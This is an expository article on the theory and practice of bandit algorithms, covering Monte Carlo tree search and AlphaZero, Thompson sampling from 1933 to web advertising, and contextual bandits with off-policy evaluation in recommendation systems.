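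AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi entirely from games against itself. After each search, it trains the policy network to predict the share of simulations each move received. The improved network then guides the next search. Good play therefore depends on both the network and the search, but UCT's theorem covers only search without a network.

### The gap in UCT's proof

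The theorem for UCT itself also lacked a valid proof. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, traced the problem to a step that treats certain random quantities as independent when they are not. Without this step, the proof does not show that the regret at each node stays close to its average except with exponentially small probability.

The claim is probably false. If the best option does badly in its first few tries, UCB1 may rarely try it again for a long time, because the logarithm in its bonus grows slowly. Jean-Yves Audibert and colleagues showed in 2009 that the chance of high regret under UCB falls only polynomially, even for an ordinary bandit with fixed averages. In a tree, these results become the rewards of the node above, where a logarithmic bonus is too small to allow for such frequent bad runs.

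Shah and colleagues proved a corrected version. For a node with t simulations, s of which tried a given move, their bonus is proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2) instead of √((ln t)/s). The error in the root's estimated value then falls like 1/√n in the number of simulations n, apart from a remainder caused by evaluating positions at the edge of the tree. With t = 10,000 and s = 100, the logarithmic bonus is 0.43 with UCB1's constant, and the polynomial bonus is 1 with a constant of 1.

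They point out that AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 successor of AlphaGo, used a bonus that scales as t^(1/2)/s, which is closer to theirs than to UCT's. Ignoring constants and the network's probability, it is the square of theirs, so both bonuses become small only once a move has had many more than √t simulations. Engineers had chosen a polynomial bonus before theorists showed that one was needed.

This theorem still does not cover AlphaGo Zero, whose bonus has a different exponent and includes the network's probabilities. Shah and colleagues did analyze search combined with learning, but their method predicts the value of a new position from the most similar known ones. To reach an error of ε, it needs a number of samples that grows like 1/ε^(d+4), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a position. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples. No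 method can do much better without further assumptions, so the success of neural networks must depend on some structure in games that the theorem does not assume.

Later theory has continued to use polynomial bonuses. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prove that a tree search for cautious planning, which puts extra weight on bad outcomes, converges to the right answer.

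### The chain environment

Convergence can still be impractically slow. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a simple problem on which UCT's regret can be as large as a tower of D − 1 exponentials, where D is the depth of the tree. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) fixes an oversight in the proof and extends the argument to AlphaZero's rule.

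The problem is like a corridor with an exit at every step. With a depth of 20, leaving at once gives a reward of 0.95, leaving after one step gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last exit. Walking all the way to the end gives 1. Until a simulation reaches the end, every reward found further along is lower than the current exit's, so the search goes further only when the exploration bonus for doing so outweighs the exit's higher average.

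Let m_d be the number of simulations that have passed through the position d steps along the corridor before any reaches the end. Orseau and Munos assume that the network gives both moves a probability of ½, and they write c for the constant after this factor of ½ has gone into it. For a simulation to go on at a position, the bonus for going on must exceed the exit's bonus by at least 1/D, which leads to

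m_{d−1} ≥ (m_d / (cD))².

The exit must also have had at least as many simulations as the corridor beyond it, since otherwise it would have both a larger bonus and a better average. Therefore at most half of the simulations at any position continue into the corridor, so m_d is at least 2^(D−d).

With D = 20 and c = 2, the position eight steps along needs at least 2^12, or 4,096, simulations. The formula then divides by 40 and squares at each step back towards the start. The position seven steps along needs about 10,500 simulations, the next ones 68,700 and 2.95 million, and the position four steps along 5.4 billion. For the start, the general formula in the paper is

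2^(2^k), where k is D − 1 − 2 log₂(cD), rounded down.

Here k is 8, so the search needs at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77. (The paper gives 2^2048 for this case, but this does not follow from its formula.) Exhaustive search of a full binary tree of depth 20 takes about 2^20 steps, or one million.

Two of the assumptions matter a great deal in practice. Orseau and Munos note that the bound does not apply to an algorithm that visits each final position only once, which is possible when nothing in the environment is random. The search would also be far shorter if the network gave a high probability to continuing, because few simulations would take the exits. The result therefore shows what can happen when the network gives no useful guidance. In real games, the equivalent is a line of play that looks worse at every step until it wins.

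The polynomial bonus in Shah and colleagues' theorem has the same problem. Coquelin and Munos had considered a bonus of the same form, and Orseau and Munos prove a doubly exponential lower bound for it. At depth 40, their formula gives 2^65,536 simulations. This is consistent with the theorem, because a rate of 1/√n describes how the error falls in the long run and leaves out constants that can depend on the depth of the tree.

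Averaging is part of the cause, because the good result at the end of the corridor is averaged with the poor results from all the exits before it. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) says that AlphaGo and AlphaZero need a large number of simulations mostly because of averaging. It proposes a value between the average and the maximum, which is close to what Coulom aimed for in Crazy Stone.

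### Search as regularized policy optimization

In 2020 Grill and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, found a different explanation of what AlphaZero's rule does. They looked at the shares of simulations that the moves receive, which form a probability distribution and therefore a policy. They proved that each new simulation goes to the move that most increases

(average value under the shares) − λ × KL(P, shares),

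where P is the network's distribution, KL is the KL divergence and λ is a number that shrinks roughly like 1/√N. The search thus looks for a policy that has a high value but stays close to the network's recommendation, and it allows larger departures as evidence accumulates. KL-regularized policy optimization, a family of training methods, uses a similar penalty with the two distributions in the opposite order.

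The best policy for this objective gives each move the probability λP(a)/(α − Q(a)), with α set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, but the search estimates their values as 0.5 and 0.6. With c = 2, the best policy still gives A 73 percent after 50 simulations, but gives B 55 percent after 800.

AlphaZero only approximates this policy, because with few simulations each move's share of them can take only a few values. If the best policy stays fixed, no move's share is off by more than (K − 1)/(K + N), where K is the number of moves and N is the number of simulations. In a chess position with 35 moves, the error is at most 4 percentage points after 800 simulations and 40 points after 50. The shares also take many simulations to reflect a promising new result, whereas the formula reflects it immediately.

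Grill and colleagues therefore used the exact policy instead of the shares, both for choosing moves and as the target for training the network. Their version reliably outperformed AlphaZero's search on Atari video games and continuous control tasks, with the largest gains when the search ran few simulations. Theorists found this explanation years after the algorithm was introduced, and it led to a better algorithm.

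The explanation takes the values Q as given, so it does not solve the corridor problem, where the search has the wrong values. Dam and colleagues analyzed whole trees with penalties of this kind and proved that the search converges exponentially fast, but to the solution of the penalized problem, which can differ from the best play.

### Tree search in later programs

The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest in the world, follows AlphaZero's method. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published a further revision called Gumbel AlphaZero. They pointed out that AlphaZero can fail to improve its network when the search does not visit every move at the root. Gumbel AlphaZero replaces the rule at the root with a bandit method designed to find the best option by the end of a fixed number of trials, rather than to minimize regret over those trials.

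DeepMind's AlphaProof applies a search modeled on AlphaZero's to mathematics. In July 2024 the company reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A position in the search is the list of statements still to prove, and a move is a proof step. Because the number of possible steps is unlimited, the program samples a few from its network and searches among them. No regret bound limits how long it may take to find a proof, but the correctness of a finished proof doesn't depend on such a bound because Lean has checked it.

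## Thompson sampling, neglected from 1933 and revived for online advertising

Programmers took upper confidence bounds from regret theory and adapted them to games, but they used Thompson sampling, another way to solve bandit problems, before theorists had proved a good regret bound for it. William Thompson of Yale University published the method in 1933, and hardly anyone used it for more than 75 years. Microsoft was already applying the idea to ads in its search engine when theorists proved the bound.

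### Thompson's rule

Thompson, who worked in Yale's pathology department, wanted to know how to divide patients between two treatments when nobody knows which is better. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) saw nothing wrong with using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action" when the action cannot wait for more. His rule gives the next patient each treatment with the probability, given the results so far, that it is the better one.

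Calculating that probability requires a starting belief about each cure rate, called a prior. Bayes' rule turns the prior into an updated belief, called the posterior. With a uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the posterior for a cure rate p after s cures and f failures is a Beta distribution, with density proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f.

Suppose treatment A has cured its only patient and nobody has had treatment B. A's cure rate a then has posterior density 2a and mean 2/3. B's rate is still uniform, so it exceeds any given a with probability 1 − a, which averages 1/3 over A's posterior. Thompson sampling therefore gives the next patient B with probability 1/3. That probability rises to 1/2 if B cures the patient, since the two treatments then have the same record, and falls to 1/6 if B fails.

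This exploration lowers the next patient's chance of a cure. On these beliefs, the chance is 67 percent with A, 61 percent under Thompson's rule, and 58 percent in a trial that splits patients equally.

A computer can apply Thompson's rule by drawing one cure rate at random from each treatment's posterior and picking the treatment with the highest draw. This chooses each treatment with exactly its posterior probability of being the best, without computing that probability. For yes-or-no results, the program stores only two counts per treatment, successes and failures.

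*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares the method with simpler rules. Suppose one option has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 tries, a second in 400 of 1,000 and a third in two of five. A program that always takes the option with the best average will probably stay with the first forever. One that sometimes picks at random will waste half of its experiments with the other two options on the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling picks the first option about 82 percent of the time, the second almost never and the third about 18 percent of the time.

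### Possible reasons for the neglect

Researchers rediscovered the rule several times, according to Russo and colleagues, but the academic literature largely ignored it. Chapelle and Li gave the best-known explanation in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling* (2011), where they suggested that the rule might be unpopular because it lacked theoretical analysis. They knew of only two papers that had attempted such an analysis, and both proved only that the rule eventually converges.

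The lack of a regret bound can explain at most part of Thompson sampling's neglect. Lai and Robbins did not work out how slowly regret can grow until 1985, so for the first fifty years it was hardly unusual for a rule to have no such bound. The explanation is more plausible for the years after 2002, when UCB1 offered a simple rule with a finite-time guarantee.

Another possible reason is competition from the Gittins index, which John Gittins published in 1979. It gives the optimal policy for someone who starts with a prior and discounts future rewards at a constant rate. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 rounds away counts for about 37 percent of one now. Thompson sampling, a rule of thumb, may have looked uninteresting next to an optimal policy, although this too is conjecture. The index also has a serious flaw if later rewards matter as much as early ones. *A Broader View of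 Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) cites a 1974 result by Michael Rothschild that the optimal policy under discounting eventually settles on one option, which may be the wrong one.

The difficulty of computation is a weak explanation for the neglect of Thompson sampling in the simple case of two treatments. Thompson had to calculate by hand, but computers in the 1970s could easily draw two random numbers per patient. Computation matters more for models with thousands or millions of weights, where programs can only approximate the posterior.

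The reasons medicine preferred other designs are better documented. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) describes the usual trial, which gives half the patients the treatment and half a placebo because this measures the difference precisely with few patients. This precision conflicts with the interests of the patients in the trial. Medical statisticians had studied designs that adapt to results since about 1960, but largely apart from bandit research.

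An American trial shows why they were cautious. In 1985 a team at the University of Michigan reported on a heart-lung machine for newborns with failing lungs. They used a "play-the-winner" rule, in which each success raises a treatment's chance of getting the next patient. The first baby got the machine and survived, the second got standard care and died, and the next ten all got the machine and survived. Critics objected that one baby on standard care was too few for a comparison, and a team in Boston ran another trial. Thompson's rule would have been just as lopsided. With uniform priors, it would have given the next baby standard care with probability 1 in 91 after those twelve results.

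### Bing, Google and Yahoo

On a website, a bad choice usually loses one click, and the next visitor arrives within seconds. In 2010 Thore Graepel and colleagues at Microsoft described adPredictor, which predicted clicks on search ads in Bing. It stores a bell-shaped distribution of plausible values for each weight in its model, instead of a single number. A program can therefore draw one set of weights at random and use them to rank the ads, which is Thompson sampling with a large model. The same year, Steven Scott of Google published a detailed study of Thompson sampling in which it compared favorably with other methods.

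Chapelle and Li, who worked at Yahoo, then ran three kinds of experiment. The first used simulated bandits with 10 or 100 options, where the best option succeeded half the time and the others succeeded 2 or 10 percentage points less often. They compared Thompson sampling with a UCB rule that used a tighter confidence bound than UCB1 and had outperformed it in their tests. Thompson sampling had lower regret than this rule, and its regret grew at close to the slowest rate that Lai and Robbins's theorem allows.

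They also simulated a news site with ten articles, in which a new article replaced an old one about every 1,000 rounds. After a million rounds, UCB's regret was 24,145 and Thompson sampling's was 9,105. When results arrived only every 1,000 rounds, UCB's regret was 226,220 and Thompson sampling's was 59,256. UCB repeats the same choice until new results arrive, whereas Thompson sampling spreads its choices, so a single mistake does less damage.

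The advertising experiment used real ads and about 13,000 real page visits an hour for four days, with an average of 1,364 eligible ads per visit. The clicks were simulated, because nobody knows whether a user would have clicked on an ad she never saw. All the programs used the same click model, which they updated every hour, and differed only in how they chose ads.

| Method | Regret in click rate, over the settings tried |
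|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.72% to 4.45% |
| LinUCB (a UCB rule for options described by features) | 4.14% to 4.99% |
| Best prediction, with 0.5% to 2% random choices | 4.98% to 5.22% |
| Best prediction only | 5.00% |
| Random choice | 31.95% |

Most of the gain over random choice came from prediction alone. Chapelle and Li suggest that the program already tried different ads because users and pages kept changing. The simulated clicks also came from a model of the same form as the one the programs were fitting, which would not be true of real users' clicks.

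The last test used 34 million visits to Yahoo's front page in June 2009, when the site picked an article at random from a pool of about 20 for each visit. Because the choices were random, the data could be used to estimate how another rule for choosing articles would have performed. UCB did well when the model was updated every ten minutes, but Thompson sampling was significantly better with a one-hour delay.

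### The regret proofs

Theorists responded before the conference paper was a year old. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, cited these experiments and gave the first proof that the rule's regret grows only logarithmically. For two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, the expected regret after T rounds is at most of order

(ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³.

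The theorem assumes that each option has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, that rewards are independent, and that the program receives each reward before choosing again. The uniform prior is part of the algorithm, not an assumption of the theorem, so the true success rates can be anything.

The proof for UCB1 does not apply to Thompson sampling, because Thompson sampling has no bonus that grows for neglected options. Suppose one treatment is known to cure 50 percent of patients. A second has an unknown cure rate of 60 percent and has failed with its first j patients. A draw from its posterior exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.5^(j+1), so the program takes an average of 2^(j+1) rounds to try it again. That is 64 rounds after five failures and 2,048 after ten.

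However, such a bad start has a probability of only 0.4^j. Multiplying the two gives 2 × 0.8^j, which shrinks as j grows, so the long waits are rare enough to add only a limited amount to the average regret. Agrawal and Goyal had to show this for every possible early record, not just unbroken failures.

In May 2012 Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in *Thompson Sampling* (2012) the sharper result that, with yes-or-no rewards and uniform priors, the rule's regret matches Lai and Robbins's lower limit in the long run. For the two headlines with click rates of 5 and 4 percent, the regret bound in UCB1's theorem is about 90 times as high as that limit.

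Neither proof gave a good bound for options that are nearly equal. When Δ = 0.01, the term 1/Δ³ is a million. Li and Chapelle (2012), in *Open Problem*, therefore asked theorists at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) that June for a bound that did not depend on the gaps. By September, Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, had proved a bound of order √(NT ln T) for N options, which matches the order of UCB1's bound and is close to the optimal √(NT).

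### What changed in practice

Chapelle and Li hoped that a regret analysis would make Thompson sampling more popular and help engineers tune it. By 2017, Russo and colleagues listed Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn, Twitter, Netflix and Adobe among its users. But they attributed the surge in popularity partly to two influential articles on its performance in experiments, and adPredictor came before any of the good regret bounds.

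Theory and practice support opposite ways of tuning Thompson sampling. Chapelle and Li got their best advertising result by halving the standard deviations of the posterior, which reduces exploration. In their simulations, a narrower posterior often lowered the average regret but led to very large regret in some runs. When Agrawal and Goyal extended their analysis in 2013 to rewards that depend linearly on d features, their proof required widening the posterior by a factor of order √d. In 2020 Nima Hamidi and Mohsen Bayati showed that without this widening, regret can grow linearly for a time exponential in d. Yahoo's click model had 2^24 possible features, for which √d is 4,096, so an engineer who followed the proof literally would explore almost at random.

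Ad systems update in batches, approximate the posterior and face changing users, and the 2012 theorems cover none of these conditions. For most deployed systems, the theorems are therefore a reason to use Thompson sampling, not a guarantee of its performance. They come close to a guarantee only in simple cases, such as a test of two versions of a web page with stable visitors and immediate yes-or-no results.

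Theorists also disagree about how well they understand Thompson sampling. The bandit researcher Sébastien Bubeck wrote in his 2019 retrospective *A decade of fun and learning* that "we now understand very precisely" how it behaves, but Qu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the way it balances exploration and exploitation was still a mystery. Bubeck was thinking of regret bounds, which do not establish what the rule optimizes. Qu and colleagues showed that with two options, each choice minimizes the sum of the next round's squared expected regret and a term for the remaining uncertainty about which option is better. They then calculated the policy that minimizes total squared regret over all future rounds. In simulations it had substantially lower regret than Thompson sampling, but it is much harder to compute.

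Thompson's original application has also made some progress. I-SPY 2, a breast cancer trial that began in 2010, gives patients a drug more often when the results so far suggest it works for their type of tumor. It also reserves a share of patients for standard treatment, which avoids the problem of the Michigan trial.

The rule assumes that success rates stay fixed. If they change, old results make the posterior too narrow, and the rule can perform badly. In the example with 600 and 400 successes in 1,000 tries each, the chance of picking the worse option is less than one in a billion billion, so the program would keep avoiding that option even if it improved enough to become the best. Engineers can give old results less weight, which keeps some exploration going but increases regret when the rates have not changed.

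Thompson sampling also never picks an option that cannot be the best, even if trying it would be informative. Suppose exactly one of 100 drugs cures a disease, and it always works. A blood test would identify the right drug but cure nobody. Thompson sampling never chooses the test, because the test cannot be the best treatment, and instead tries the drugs one by one. On average, about 50 patients get a useless drug before one is cured.

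## Contextual bandits and off-policy evaluation in recommendation systems

UCB1 and the simplest form of Thompson sampling look for the one option that is best on average. But a news site usually knows something about each visitor, such as her age or the sections she reads, and the best article for a teenager may be a poor choice for a pensioner. In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees these features, called the context, before each choice. Regret is then measured against the best policy, which can assign different options to different contexts, instead of against the best single option.

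A site cannot treat each visitor as a separate bandit problem, because most people do not visit often enough. The learner has to apply what it learns from one visitor to similar visitors.

### LinUCB

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced LinUCB, an algorithm that extends upper confidence bounds to contextual bandits. The team was mostly from Yahoo and included Robert Schapire, a co-inventor of AdaBoost. LinUCB assumes that an article's click rate is a weighted sum of the visitor's features, with unknown weights for each article.

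For each article, the program stores a matrix A, which starts as the identity matrix, and a vector b, which starts at zero. When a visitor with features x arrives, it takes these steps:

1. It estimates each article's weights as θ = A⁻¹b. This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights.
2. It gives each article the index θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where α sets the amount of exploration.
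3. It shows the article with the highest index.
4. It records the reward r, which is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and adds xxᵀ to that article's A and rx to its b.

The square root is large when the article has had few visitors like the current one. Suppose the features record only whether a visitor is under or over 40, and an article has had five clicks from 99 younger visitors and none from three older ones. A then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal, the estimated click rates are 5 percent and 0, and the square roots are 1/10 and 1/2. With α = 0.2, the article's index is 0.07 for a younger visitor and 0.10 for an older one, so the program may still show it to older visitors.

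Li and colleagues gave a formula for α that makes the index a valid confidence bound. For 95 percent confidence, α is about 2.4. After 10,000 displays to one age group, the bonus would still be 0.024, about half of a 5 percent click rate. They warned that the formula could be too cautious and chose α by trying different values on one day of data.

Their formula also assumes that the rewards behind an estimate are independent of each other, which fails when earlier clicks determine which article the program shows. In 2011 Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori, Dávid Pál and Csaba Szepesvári published confidence bounds that do not need this assumption. Li and colleagues outlined a regret bound of order √(KdT) for K articles and d features, ignoring logarithms, but it required a fixed set of articles, and Yahoo's editors refreshed theirs every hour. The theory therefore gave LinUCB its form and a reason to trust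 it, but it did not guarantee the algorithm's performance on Yahoo's front page.

### The Yahoo experiment

Testing many algorithms on live visitors is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues instead used a log of visits from May 2009 for which Yahoo had picked the main article at random. To test an algorithm, they went through the log in order and had the algorithm choose an article for each visit. If it chose the one the visitor had seen, they kept the visit and let the algorithm learn from the result. Otherwise, they skipped the visit. Chapelle and Li later also used visits with randomly picked articles.

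With K articles, this "replay" keeps one visit in K on average. Because the logged choice was random, whether a visit is kept does not depend on who the visitor was or whether she clicked. Li and colleagues proved that the kept visits have the same distribution as a live run if visits are independent draws from a fixed distribution.

They compressed more than 1,000 facts about each visitor into six numbers, five measuring the visitor's closeness to different groups of readers and one constant. They used 4.7 million visits from 1 May for tuning and about 36 million from 3 to 9 May for the comparison. For each algorithm they calculated a learning click rate, from visits on which the algorithm explores, and a deployment click rate, from visits on which the site shows whichever article currently looks best. The main rival was epsilon-greedy, which shows a random article with a small probability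 epsilon and otherwise the one with the highest estimated click rate. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random choice.

| Algorithm | Deployment, all data | Learning, all data | Deployment, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no features | 1.596 | 1.326 | 1.234 |
| UCB, no features | 1.594 | 1.569 | 1.354 |
| Epsilon-greedy with features | 1.769 | 1.309 | 1.262 |
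| LinUCB | 1.795 | 1.647 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some weights shared by all articles | 1.730 | 1.663 | 1.482 |

The abstract reports that LinUCB got 12.5 percent more clicks than epsilon-greedy without features. Most of that gain came from the features, since epsilon-greedy with features gained 10.8 percent over the same baseline. In deployment, the confidence bound added only about 1.5 percent to this, but it made a large difference during exploration and when data were scarce.

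### Inverse propensity scoring

Off-policy evaluation uses the logs of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would have done. The basic replay method needs logs of uniformly random choices. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) works with logs from any random policy that gave every option some chance of being chosen. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the idea behind IPS in 1952.

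Each record must contain the context x, the article shown a, the reward r and the probability p with which the old policy chose that article for that visitor. The estimated reward of a new policy π is

(1/N) × the sum of r/p over the records in which π would also have chosen a,

where N is the number of all records.

This estimate is unbiased. If r is a visitor's reward for the article that π would choose, and the old policy shows her that article with probability p, then her record contributes r/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its average contribution is p × r/p = r, which is what π would have earned from her. The argument fails if the log contains the wrong p, or if p is zero, because then the log has no data on how such visitors respond to that article.

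An estimate from logged data has a larger random error than a live test with the same number of visitors. Suppose the old policy showed ten articles equally often and the new one has a true click rate of 5 percent. A record contributes 10 if both policies chose the same article and the visitor clicked, which has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and 0 otherwise. The variance is 100 × 0.005 − 0.05² = 0.4975, so the standard error with 100,000 records is √(0.4975/100,000), or about 0.0022. A live test on 100,000 visitors has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and a standard error of about 0.0007. The log would need about 1.05 million records to match it.

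However, engineers can reuse the same log to evaluate any other policy. Testing 11 policies live on 100,000 visitors each takes 1.1 million visitors, while a log can evaluate all 11 to the same precision with fewer. When engineers search a large class for the best policy, the bound on the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, as in PAC learning.

### The doubly robust estimator

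Another approach, the direct method, fits a model that predicts the reward of each option and averages its predictions for the options that the new policy would choose. The resulting estimate has little random error, but any mistakes in the model carry over into it. Dudík, Langford and Li combined the two methods in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). Their estimator starts from the model's prediction for the option that π would choose. If the logged option is the same, the estimator adds the correction (r − prediction)/p.

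Dudík, Langford and Li proved that the doubly robust estimator's bias is the average product of two errors, one in the reward model and one in the logged probabilities, so the estimator is unbiased if either is correct. Suppose an item's true click rate is 5 percent, the model predicts 6 percent, and the log gives the probability of showing the item as 0.125 when it was 0.1. The direct method, which relies on the model alone, is off by 1 percentage point. Inverse propensity scoring gives 0.05 × 0.1/0.125, or 4 percent, and is also off by 1 point. The doubly robust estimate is 5.2 percent, which is off by 0.2 points.

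The estimator can also reduce random error, by an amount that depends on the rewards. In the example with ten articles and a 5 percent click rate, even a perfect model would lower the standard error only from 0.00223 to 0.00218, because nearly all of the error comes from the randomness of single clicks. If the context and the option fully determined the reward, a perfect model would remove all the extra error that comes from using a log. The tests by Dudík and colleagues were closer to this second situation. They used nine standard classification data sets, in which each example has one right answer, and revealed the result of only one randomly chosen answer per example. The doubly robust estimates had smaller errors than IPS, and the direct method had a much larger bias than either.

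### From an optimal algorithm to MSN's home page

IPS can also guide exploration, since a learner can use its own log to estimate the reward of every policy in a class. For K options, N policies and T rounds, the best possible regret is of order √(KT ln N). The EXP4 algorithm reaches this rate by keeping a weight for every policy, much as Hedge does for every expert, but this is impractical when there are a billion policies.

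*Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) avoids such a list. IPS turns each record into an ordinary training example by giving the chosen option the reward r/p and all others zero. Classification software can then search for the policy with the highest estimated reward. An earlier algorithm, from a 2011 paper that its authors nicknamed the "monster paper", also used such software but needed on the order of T⁵ searches. The new one needs about √(KT/ln N). For ten options (K), a million rounds (T) and a billion policies (N), that is about 700 searches instead of 10³⁰, leaving out constants and logarithms.

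The algorithm chooses at random among a small set of policies, with weights that satisfy two conditions. Policies that look bad get little weight. The algorithm must also take each policy's preferred actions often enough to keep the variance of that policy's IPS estimate low, with a stricter limit on variance for policies that look good.

The experiment used Online Cover, a faster version that updates a fixed number of policies after every example. The proof does not cover this version. On 781,265 news documents, its error was 5.3 percent, against 14.8 percent for epsilon-greedy and 5.1 percent for a program that saw all the correct labels. It did best with only one policy and a small amount of random choice that decreased over time, so most of the theorem's machinery was unnecessary on these data.

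Microsoft turned this research into a general product, the Decision Service, which Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016) describe in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*. It runs a loop of exploring, logging, learning and deploying. On MSN's home page, it chose among tens of articles that editors had selected, using the visitor's location and, for logged-in visitors, age and reading history. It updated its policy every five minutes.

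In a two-week test, it raised the click rate by more than 25 percent over the editors' ordering in one section of the page, and by 5.3 percent in another section with ten times the traffic. MSN made it the default for logged-in users in early 2016. These are the developers' own figures, and they do not separate the value of context from the value of learning quickly. Another customer, TrackRevenue, provides a clearer comparison because its earlier program was already epsilon-greedy but ignored context. Its revenue rose by 18 percent.

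The service offered Cover, a theoretically optimal algorithm, but MSN used epsilon-greedy and made a third of its choices at random. With 30 articles to choose from, each would have at least a 1.1 percent chance of appearing, so an inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimate could count a single click up to about 90 times.

### Recording the right probabilities

The proof for IPS assumes correct records, and producing them was the hard part. MSN's editors sometimes locked a story in place, which could override the program's choice. A typical logging system would then record the editors' story with the probability of the article the program had picked.

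Suppose the program chooses among ten articles, but the editors lock story B for one visit in ten. On locked visits, the log records the probability p of the article the program had picked, so the average of 1/p is the sum of p × 1/p over the ten articles, which is 10. The estimated click rate of a policy that always shows B is therefore ten times the true rate on locked visits and correct on the rest, which makes the overall estimate 1.9 times the true rate.

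Agarwal, Bird and colleagues used MSN's data to simulate this and other errors they had met in practice. When they overrode 10 percent of the choices, performance estimated in training differed from performance on test data by a factor of 3.0. When the program's own choice leaked into the features it learned from, the factor was 8.7. With correct data, the two estimates always agreed to within 5 percent. The Decision Service therefore recorded the context, choice and probability together at the moment of the decision, in the same component that drew the random number. It added the reward after a waiting time that was the same for every article, because otherwise articles that attract quick clicks would look better than they are.

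Even perfectly recorded data can become outdated. A policy trained on one day of MSN data got 73 percent of a freshly trained policy's click rate the next day and 46 percent the day after.

Microsoft later sold a similar service called Azure Personalizer, with one call to rank options and another to report rewards. According to Microsoft's *Personalizer documentation*, customers could not create new Personalizer resources from 20 September 2023, and the service would retire on 1 October 2026. The decision may have had little to do with how well contextual bandits work, since Microsoft was also retiring two unrelated AI services, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is retiring several Azure AI Services*. Vowpal Wabbit, the open-source learning program inside the Decision Service, does not depend on Personalizer.

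### Greedy algorithms and what theory still adds

John Langford, who worked on LinUCB, the doubly robust estimator, *Taming the Monster* and the Decision Service, also helped run a test that reflected poorly on much of the theory. In *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018) turned more than 500 classification data sets into bandit problems by revealing only whether the chosen answer was right. The best method overall was RegCB, a confidence-bound method that includes LinUCB as a special case. A purely greedy algorithm, which always takes the option with the best prediction and never explores on purpose, came a close second.

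They compared the methods on 330 data sets that they had not used to choose settings. For each pair, they counted the data sets on which one method was significantly better than the other, minus those on which it was significantly worse. Greedy beat epsilon-greedy by 54 and a version of Online Cover by 10, but lost to RegCB by 7. That version of Online Cover did best when they tuned each method separately for every data set. The results also depended on the numbers used to encode right and wrong answers. With a different encoding, greedy lost to RegCB by 64.

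Greedy can work because its best guess differs from visitor to visitor, so it still learns about many options. Chapelle and Li suggested much the same explanation for Yahoo's ads. Methods built for the worst case explore more than such easy problems need. But the comparison assumed that the data do not change over time, which is rarely true of a news site. Also, 404 of the 525 multiclass data sets had only two possible answers.

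Theory also shows that greedy can fail badly on problems that need deliberate exploration. And because greedy chooses without randomness, its logs give every other option a probability of zero, so IPS cannot use them to evaluate a policy that would choose differently. Bietti and colleagues found that epsilon-greedy, which did poorly at earning rewards, produced the best logs for this purpose. MSN's random third also produced logs suited to evaluating other policies.

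The IPS theorem comes closest to a guarantee in this section because its main condition concerns random numbers that engineers generate themselves, while LinUCB's theorem depends on how visitors behave. Later theory has also become easier to use. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) shows how to reach optimal regret with ordinary regression. Its algorithm finds the option with the highest predicted reward and chooses each of the others with probability 1/(K + γ × gap), where K is the number of options, the gap is how far an option's predicted reward falls below the highest, and γ grows over time. With ten options and γ = 1,000, an option predicted to be 2 percentage points worse is chosen 3.3 percent of the time, and one predicted to be 20 points worse is chosen 0.5 percent of the time. No probability is ever zero, so the logs remain usable for off-policy evaluation. The regret bound requires that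 the model be able to represent the true average rewards.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

LinUCB is still in use. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes a retail site that used it to reorder the product rows on its product pages. In a live test of almost two weeks, it got a higher click rate than a fixed, rule-based order. The paper calls offline comparison of bandit algorithms infeasible because logs contain rewards only for the deployed policy's choices. Offline comparison is infeasible with logs from LinUCB alone, which chooses without randomness, but Yahoo had solved the problem in 2009 by showing randomly chosen articles on some visits.

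The push-message system in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) similarly uses LinUCB to choose among five messages but makes 10 percent of choices uniformly at random, so every message has at least a 2 percent chance of being chosen. Offline checks before launch also showed that one candidate reward would have steered the program away from the company's main goal.

Regret bounds don't help with choosing the reward. The fantasy-sports company Dream11 uses a contextual bandit to pick contests for its users, and extended it to all of them from May 2025. According to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026), the bandit's reward gave revenue a weight of 1, and short-term engagement and long-term retention a weight of 0.5 each.

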